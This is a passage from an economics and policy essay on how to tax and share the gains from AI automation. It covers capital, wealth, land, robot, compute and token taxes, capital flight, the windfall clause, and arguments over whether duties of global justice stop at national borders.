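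The table puts numbers on this, using an economy with a 40% capital share and an elasticity of substitution of 1, and ignoring depreciation.

| | Before the tax | 25% tax, same amount of capital | 25% tax, after savers cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 82.5 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 49.5 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Wages plus revenue | 60 | 70 | 57.8 |

Workers gain at first, because the existing machines don't disappear when the tax starts. Once savers have adjusted, workers are worse off than before the tax, even if they receive every dollar of the revenue. The damage grows with capital's share of income. If that share were 70%, the same tax would eventually cut wages by 49% instead of 17%.

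Albrecht adds that easy substitution makes this worse, because firms shed more capital when it becomes expensive. That is right about output, but for a modest tax the fall in hourly pay depends mainly on capital's share. The extra loss of capital mostly reduces output and the revenue available to share.

Trammell and Patel reach the opposite conclusion because they assume that human labour is no longer a bottleneck. While machines still need workers, investment continues until the return falls to the minimum savers will accept. A tax then reduces investment until the pre-tax return rises enough to cover it, and wages fall because there is less capital. But if machines can do everything without workers, the return might stay at 20% however many machines there are. A tax that cuts it to 15% still leaves savers with more than the 5% they would accept, so they keep investing. The tax slows growth,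 but wages no longer depend on how much capital there is.

Both sides could therefore be right about different periods. Albrecht is mostly writing about the transition. He accepts that a government can't rely on taxing wages once they are close to zero, but points out that it could still tax consumption or land. Trammell and Patel concede that a consumption tax could equalise what people spend, but say that only redistributing capital can keep wealth, and the power that goes with it, from concentrating. Adopting their tax too early would risk lowering wages, but if a government waited too long, it might no longer be able to tax the owners of capital.

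### Capital flight

A country that taxes capital can also lose it to countries that don't. Owners rarely ship a factory abroad, but they can build the next one there. In an example from Trammell and Patel, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment into the other. With a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. With a 20% return it takes just over two years, and with a 100% return about seven months.

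Faster progress would speed this up further, since equipment would soon become obsolete and owners could put its replacement somewhere else. Full automation would also remove the need to build where skilled workers live. Robot factories could go to almost empty countries, or perhaps to international waters and space, where no government has the right to tax them.

Large countries can now pressure tax havens because havens have small populations and therefore small economies. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on American payments to any foreign bank that failed to report its US account holders. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots might be too powerful to threaten.

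Trammell and Patel conclude that a capital tax would need strong international agreement, and hope that AI could help monitor and enforce it. Albrecht replies that an agreement would stop owners from moving their capital but not from saving less.

### Wealth and inheritance

A wealth tax takes a percentage of what people own each year, so it applies even to shares in AI companies that pay no dividends. But it takes a smaller share of the gains from people who earn higher returns. If two people each own $1 million, and one earns 5% a year while the other earns 20%, a 1% wealth tax takes $10,000 from both. That is a fifth of the first person's return and a twentieth of the second's. Officials must also estimate the value of private companies, which have no stock market price.

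In theory, a one-time surprise tax on existing wealth would do no economic damage, because owners can't undo the saving they have already done. Korinek and Lockwood reject it as impractical. Owners could reasonably call it expropriation, and they would save less if they expected another.

Taxing large inheritances may discourage saving less than taxing living owners. Trammell and Patel report that around half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they had planned for. They would tax large inheritances and top up small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby.

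But the state collects an inheritance tax only once a generation. A fortune that grows 20% a year is worth 237 times the original sum after thirty years, and heirs who pay a 40% inheritance tax still have 142 times that sum. Over those thirty years, the tax has the same effect as an annual wealth tax of about 1.7%. If AI lengthened rich people's lives, the state would collect inheritance tax even less often.

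### Land and natural resources

Landowners can't move land abroad, and almost nobody makes more of it, so a tax on its unimproved value needn't reduce the supply. A tax on beach rents in the seaside town, for example, wouldn't reduce the amount of beach. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing radio spectrum, satellite orbits and some unique datasets in the same way. They are more cautious about mineral deposits, because a heavy tax might stop companies from looking for new ones.

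Trammell and Patel point out that natural resources earn at most about 5% of income, and that a tax can't take more than this because nobody would want to own a field if the tax on it exceeded what it could earn. Taking the full 5% of GDP would nearly cover the compensation in Tabarrok's techno-optimist scenario, but it would replace only a fifth of present US taxes. Taxing city land would add something, because people pay a lot to live and work near each other. Officials would have to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system, or the tax would discourage farmers from building one.

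Growiec and colleagues point out that a tax on energy has a similar appeal, because AI needs electricity and meters already record how much people use. If the tax made polluters pay for the damage they cause, it could also make the economy more efficient. But AI companies could reduce their bills by designing chips and software that use less power.

### Robots

A robot tax makes it more expensive for a firm to replace people. Lawmakers first have to define a robot, and the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks what counts as one in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). South Korea's "robot tax", the best-known working example, doesn't require that definition. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that it is a change to the country's tax credit for investment in automation.

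In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) argue for a temporary tax on robots. In their model, robots replace routine workers and help everyone else. The government wants to support the routine workers, but it can see only people's incomes, not their abilities. If it is too generous to people on low incomes, skilled workers can claim the same support by working fewer hours. A robot tax narrows the wage gap, so skilled workers are less tempted to do this and the government can give routine workers more help.

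The tax also gives young people less reason to learn non-routine skills, so it is most useful while many workers are too old to retrain. In the model Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles describe on VoxEU, the best rate is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third, and zero after those workers retire.

The zero tax depends on young people being able to train for work that machines can't do. If AI also takes over non-routine work, the model no longer describes the choice they face. In a related model from *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), taxing AI becomes worthwhile when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* bases its charge per automated task on lost sales. Neither of the other two results depends on those lost sales, so a government could accept one argument for taxing automation and reject the other.

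### Compute and tokens

A compute tax falls on chips or their use. The economist Simon Johnson has called it a sensible way to slow automation. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that quotes his remark, rejects the idea that the tax code favours capital over labour. Growiec and colleagues see compute as a lasting source of revenue, because they expect nearly all income to flow to hardware after full automation.

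Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save compute taxes for that later economy. Until then, they would tax AI services that people buy for themselves and exempt the AI that businesses use. Taxing a factory's robots or computing power pushes the factory to make the same thing in a more expensive way, while taxing a household's robot cleaning service raises money without affecting how firms produce.

Governments could instead cap the number of robots and chips, sell permits to build them and pay the money out as a dividend. Growiec and colleagues discuss one such plan and think permits would be harder to evade than a tax because companies would have to buy them before building anything.

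A token tax falls on the output of AI models. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that it has an unusual combination of advantages: it rises with use, officials can audit it, and it poses little risk to innovation. In August, three members of the US House of Representatives proposed taxing large AI companies at 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever raises more. The rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5%, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). At the lowest rate, a company with OpenAI's annual revenue of about $50 billion would pay about $1.5 billion, or a little over $4 for each American.

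Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to reduce inequality at first, perhaps by more than a capital tax, because so few people own AI companies. In the long run, they expect it to lose its tax base as software's share of income shrinks. If the price of tokens fell by 90% while people used five times as many, spending on tokens would halve, and so would the revenue from a 2% tax, even if the economy had grown tenfold. A fixed charge per token would keep raising money, but it would make up a growing share of the price.

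The tax base could last longer if AI companies faced little competition. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that model owners can keep charging more than their costs. In its simulation, this extra profit is the only lasting surplus to tax, because competition drives the net return on machines to zero.

### Should AI spread first?

Some critics would postpone most of these taxes. City Journal's *AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution* (2026) argues that governments should first make sure AI spreads through firms and public services, because otherwise there will be little to share. It says the main obstacles are shortages of energy, data centres and investment, which taxes and labour rules could worsen. Wider use could also share the gains directly, by giving small businesses access to expert skills and helping governments issue permits faster. The article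 cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could raise world GDP by about 7% over ten years.

This is a strong argument against taxing the chips, robots and tokens that businesses use, at least at high rates, but a weaker one against small changes. The Tax Foundation estimates that a US proposal to stop data centres from deducting the full cost of their equipment immediately would reduce long-run growth by less than 0.05%. However, the change would raise only about $3 billion a year, and the Tax Foundation warns that such proposals could push investment overseas.

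The argument is weakest against taxes on rent, the return beyond what investors needed to go ahead. Suppose a government taxes profits at 50% but lets a firm deduct a $100 investment immediately, so the firm pays only $50 after the tax saving. If the project returns $120 a year later, the government takes $60 and the firm keeps $60. The firm earns 20% on its $50, as it would have without the tax. If investors needed only a 5% return, $15 of the $120 is rent, and the government ends up with half of it.

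Korinek and Lockwood describe this kind of tax but warn that it is hard to run. It must not let firms deduct interest as well as the cost of their investments. US law often allows both, which can turn the tax on a data centre built with borrowed money into a subsidy. The government also has to share losses by paying firms that have no profits to deduct from. Otherwise it taxes successful projects without compensating failed ones, which discourages risk-taking. A high profit may also be a fair reward for taking a risk. Owners can sometimes move the rights to an AI model to a low-tax country, wherever its servers are.

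These difficulties are a reason to start designing the tax early. It would collect little until AI companies earned large rents, so it need not slow the spread of AI. Waiting also shifts the tax onto later investors. People who bought Anthropic shares in November paid a price that reflected the profits they expected. A new tax on those profits in 2030 would fall on them, while founders and early backers who had sold by then would keep their gains.

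## Should the gains be shared across borders?

Sharing the gains from AI across borders would help the people who need them most, but no institution can make rich countries do it. Most current plans would pay only one country's citizens. Senator Sanders's fund would pay dividends to Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, also wants AI companies to hand over half of their equity, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026). The Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on the economic effects of AI, warns in its *Brief #12* that American equity plans raise questions about inequality between countries.

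### Countries that import their AI

A government can compensate the losers from AI by taxing the winners, but in many countries the winners are beyond the government's reach. In June 2025 The New York Times reported Oxford University data showing that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies ran most of those centres.

Suppose the translation firm from the earlier example buys its AI from a foreign supplier, so the $15 fee goes abroad. On each contract, customers and the firm's owners gain $35 between them, while translators and the state lose $50. Even a tax that took all the gains couldn't cover the losses unless the translators found other work worth at least $15. If the customers are foreign too, the country is $45 worse off and has only $5 of gains left to tax.

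Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, describe this kind of loss as a fall in a country's terms of trade, meaning that its exports buy fewer imports. They want international tax rules that would let countries tax digital sales within their borders. Such rules would help, but a 20% tax on the supplier's fee would raise only $3 a contract, and the supplier might add it to the price.

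### The end of catch-up growth

Poor countries have usually caught up with rich ones by putting their workers to better use. According to Trammell and Patel, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. They could import existing equipment and methods, while the richest countries had to invent new ones.

Suppose a poor country has a tenth as much capital per worker as a rich one, with the same technology, an elasticity of substitution of 1 and a capital share of 40%. It produces about 40% as much per worker, and an extra machine earns about four times as much there, because machines are scarce and workers are plentiful. Investors therefore have a reason to build in the poor country, and wages rise when they do. (Weak institutions and poor schooling often get in the way.)

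Under full automation, a machine needs no workers, so it earns no more in a country with plenty of workers. If two countries reinvest at the same rate, the one that starts with a tenth of the other's capital per person will always have a tenth of its income per person. Korinek and Stiglitz argued in 2021 that AI could halt or reverse catch-up growth by making labour less valuable, and Trammell and Patel extend the argument to full automation.

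Poor countries could still grow quickly in absolute terms. If capital grew by 20% a year, a country with an income of $5,000 per person would have about $31,000 after ten years, while one that started with $50,000 would have about $310,000. But the income would go to the owners of the capital, who might live elsewhere.

Natural resources offer a few countries a way to share in the gains from AI. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil. But natural resources account for only a small part of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. AI that helped the world use less oil would also hurt countries that depend on selling it.

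Poor countries could start to lose long before full automation. In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's models, poor countries export the products of unskilled labour and rich countries supply the capital. If there are three units of capital for each unit of labour, and a new technology raises capital's share of income from 40% to 50%, world output rises by 12% but wages fall by 7%. Capital owners gain nearly four times as much as workers lose, so a rich country could tax its owners to compensate its workers, but a country with only labour to sell has no capital owners to tax.

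Korinek and Stiglitz accept that wages may recover as the new technology attracts more investment, unless land or other natural resources run short. They also think China has changed enough to be among the winners.

### Cheap expertise

AI could instead speed up catch-up growth while people still have work to do, by bringing expertise to places that lack it. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, studied 39,849 patient visits in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI tool that checked their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no significant difference in whether patients felt better afterwards.

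A World Bank experiment in Nigeria, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), gave secondary school students six weeks of after-school English lessons with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching time.

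These are real benefits, and a country doesn't need to own any AI to receive them. They haven't yet spread far. The IMF working paper found that high-income countries accounted for 96% of the value of time saved. People also need some income to buy the service, or a government that can buy it for them. If foreign machines replaced most of a country's exports, its clinics might have excellent advice but no money for medicine.

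### A promise to everyone

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the common good principle: people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, says he wanted early agreement because people find it easier to promise to share when they don't know who will end up with the most. A contributor quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, makes the same point and adds that whoever gains the power may feel differently. This resembles Rawls's argument about fair rules, except that the uncertainty is real rather than imagined. That uncertainty is shrinking, because everyone can now see which companies and countries are ahead.

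Bostrom suggested that a company could keep the promise with a "windfall clause", under which shareholders would receive profits up to some very high limit and humanity would receive the rest. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, developed this into a contract that would bind a company to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous. The amount would depend on the company's pre-tax profit as a share of world output, with rates that rise in steps like those of an income tax.

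Suppose the world produces $120 trillion a year and one company earns $2.4 trillion, or 2% of that. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative schedule, it would owe about a tenth of its profit:

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in this bracket | Rate | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1,200 billion | 20% | $240 billion |
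| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| Total | $2,400 billion | | $250.8 billion |

Divided equally, that is about $31 a year for each person on Earth. A company that earned 20% of world output would owe about a third of its profit, or roughly $1,000 per person. In 2020, only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned enough to reach even the 1% rate.

The high threshold keeps the expected cost of the promise low. If directors saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of the profit in the example, that cost would be about $250 million a year. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing, as they would a grant of share options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, the year it was valued at $100 million, and they eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. Signing might also help a company recruit staff and avoid hostile regulation.

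This case gets weaker as success becomes more likely. Investors who valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion presumably already expect very large profits, and might object if its directors now promised some of them to the rest of the world.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax would have more democratic legitimacy and might be easier to enforce. They prefer the clause mainly because a national tax would mostly help the citizens of the country that collected it. They would let a fair and well-designed global tax replace it.

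### Enforcement and control

Some ways of escaping the clause are easy to block. The contract can count the profits of every subsidiary, so a company can't hide them in one that never signed. Selling the AI to another company wouldn't help much either, because the sale price would count as profit.

The company's power is a harder problem. A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars might be able to bribe officials or overwhelm a court with lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the fund that receives the money a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures might work if the company still feared the law, but otherwise no contract could do much.

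The clause must also specify who decides how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues consider elected decision-makers, a role for international organisations and a right for individuals to sue. If the company's executives decided instead, the clause could greatly increase their influence. In the example, a founder with 2% of the shares would have a claim to about $43 billion of the remaining profit but might direct $251 billion in donations. Rival executives might then race harder, to win that power for themselves or to keep it from someone whose politics they hate.

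### When companies gain by joining

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, find that the clause could instead make a race safer. In their model, companies can give up safety for speed, and the fastest wins. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every company gets nothing. Companies take more risks when they have more "enmity", which measures how much they would mind a rival winning, from 0 (no worse than winning themselves) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the leader's advantage is smaller than the enmity:

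Chance of avoiding disaster = leader's advantage ÷ enmity

With an advantage of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the chance is 25%. The table shows what happens if both companies pledge half of the prize. In the middle column, the money goes to causes that both quite like, and enmity is only 0.2. The last column shows the same calculation for the fear about executives, where the winner values the donations as much as profit and the loser thinks they are as bad as a disaster.

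| | No clause | Causes both like | Causes the winner chooses and the loser hates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 25% | 45% | 22% |
| Value to the winner (1 = a certain win) | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Value to the loser | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

Both companies gain from the clause in the middle column, because a safer race is worth more to them than the money they give up, but both lose in the last column. The design of the fund therefore matters as much as the size of the pledge, and companies should agree on who will receive the money before anyone wins the race.

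Bova and colleagues find that companies benefit from signing the clause in a wide range of cases, especially when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. But the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and each has to trust the others to pay. A leader with an advantage of 0.8 or more would have no reason to cut corners even without the clause, so signing would only cost it money.

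### The Windfall Trust and the companies

The Future of Life Institute also began designing a fund that could receive this kind of money, described in *The Windfall Trust*. Everyone born on Earth would be entitled to a share. Payments would start with the poorest people and eventually guarantee everyone a minimum income. By late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate non-profit.

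Much of the Windfall Trust's recent work has been policy advice. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* promises tools to help governments assess risks and design responses. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, the Trust helped bring 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations to Washington in July 2026 to plan for two possible futures.

AI companies have done more to support research on these ideas than to commit themselves to sharing their gains. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* includes a Windfall Trust project on national working groups, and OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* calls windfall mechanisms worth studying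 and testing. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports that Anthropic has proposed wage insurance and investment accounts now, and payments like a UBI only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. None of these proposals is a binding promise to people in other countries.

### A zero-sum prompt and a £1 donation

Political talk about winning and losing might make people less willing to share with foreigners. In the Durham University working paper *Zero-Sum Views and Support for Redistribution Across Borders*, Balietti and Marino-Fages (2026) tested this on 2,116 British adults. They asked a random half to recall a time when one person could succeed only if someone else lost out, and the other half to recall a time when several people could succeed without harming each other. Each group then worked through three imaginary decisions that reinforced the idea in its prompt. Neither prompt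 mentioned redistribution.

Participants could then give some or all of a £1 bonus to a charity that fights poverty abroad. Among those who received no other information, 83.1% gave something after the positive prompt and 76.3% after the zero-sum one. The average gifts were similar, at 54p and 51p respectively. Support for global redistribution, migration and globalisation was slightly lower after the zero-sum prompt, but these differences could be due to chance.

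The experiment also shows why it is risky to infer causes from surveys. People who already held zero-sum views were more likely to say they supported global redistribution, much as zero-sum Americans in Chinoy and colleagues' survey were more supportive of redistribution at home. But prompting people to think in zero-sum terms made them less likely to give.

Balietti and Marino-Fages told another random half of participants where their household ranked in the world income distribution. About 85% had placed themselves too low. Roughly 80% of those who learned their rank gave after either prompt, so the information seems to have cancelled the prompts' effect.

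Giving away £1 is very different from voting for higher taxes. The experiment also had no neutral group, so the gap between the groups may be due to the positive prompt encouraging giving, rather than the zero-sum prompt discouraging it.

### Do duties of justice stop at the border?

If governments should simply do as much good as they can, borders matter little. If Sanders's fund sent its yearly payout to the world's poorest instead of to Americans, each of the roughly 800 million people living on less than $3 a day would get about $440, raising their incomes by at least 40%.

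Thomas Nagel argued in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005) that justice requires more than this kind of concern for others, but only among people who live under the same state. A state forces its citizens to obey laws made in their name, so it owes them a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. On his view, Americans owe no such justification to Kenyans, who don't live under American law. Nagel still thought rich countries had a humanitarian duty to relieve desperate need.

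Charles Beitz had taken the opposite view in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He argued that Rawls's difference principle should apply to the whole world because countries trade and invest under shared rules. AI makes this argument stronger. A Kenyan translator can lose work to an American model, and US export controls help determine which countries can buy the best chips, though the people affected have no vote in the United States. The argument from common inheritance also applies across borders, because companies trained the models on writing from all over the world.

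Rawls himself rejected a global difference principle. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined two countries that start equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a slower life, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first country to help the second, because both had chosen freely. He accepted a duty to help poor societies, but only until they could support just institutions.

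Rawls's example fits AI badly. Few countries chose to be without AI companies, and under full automation a country that started with little capital couldn't catch up by working harder, though it might after several generations if it saved more than the rich countries. Rawls could still say that a country with decent institutions and enough to live on has no claim to more. Beitz would reply that a child born there did nothing to deserve a smaller share than one born in California.
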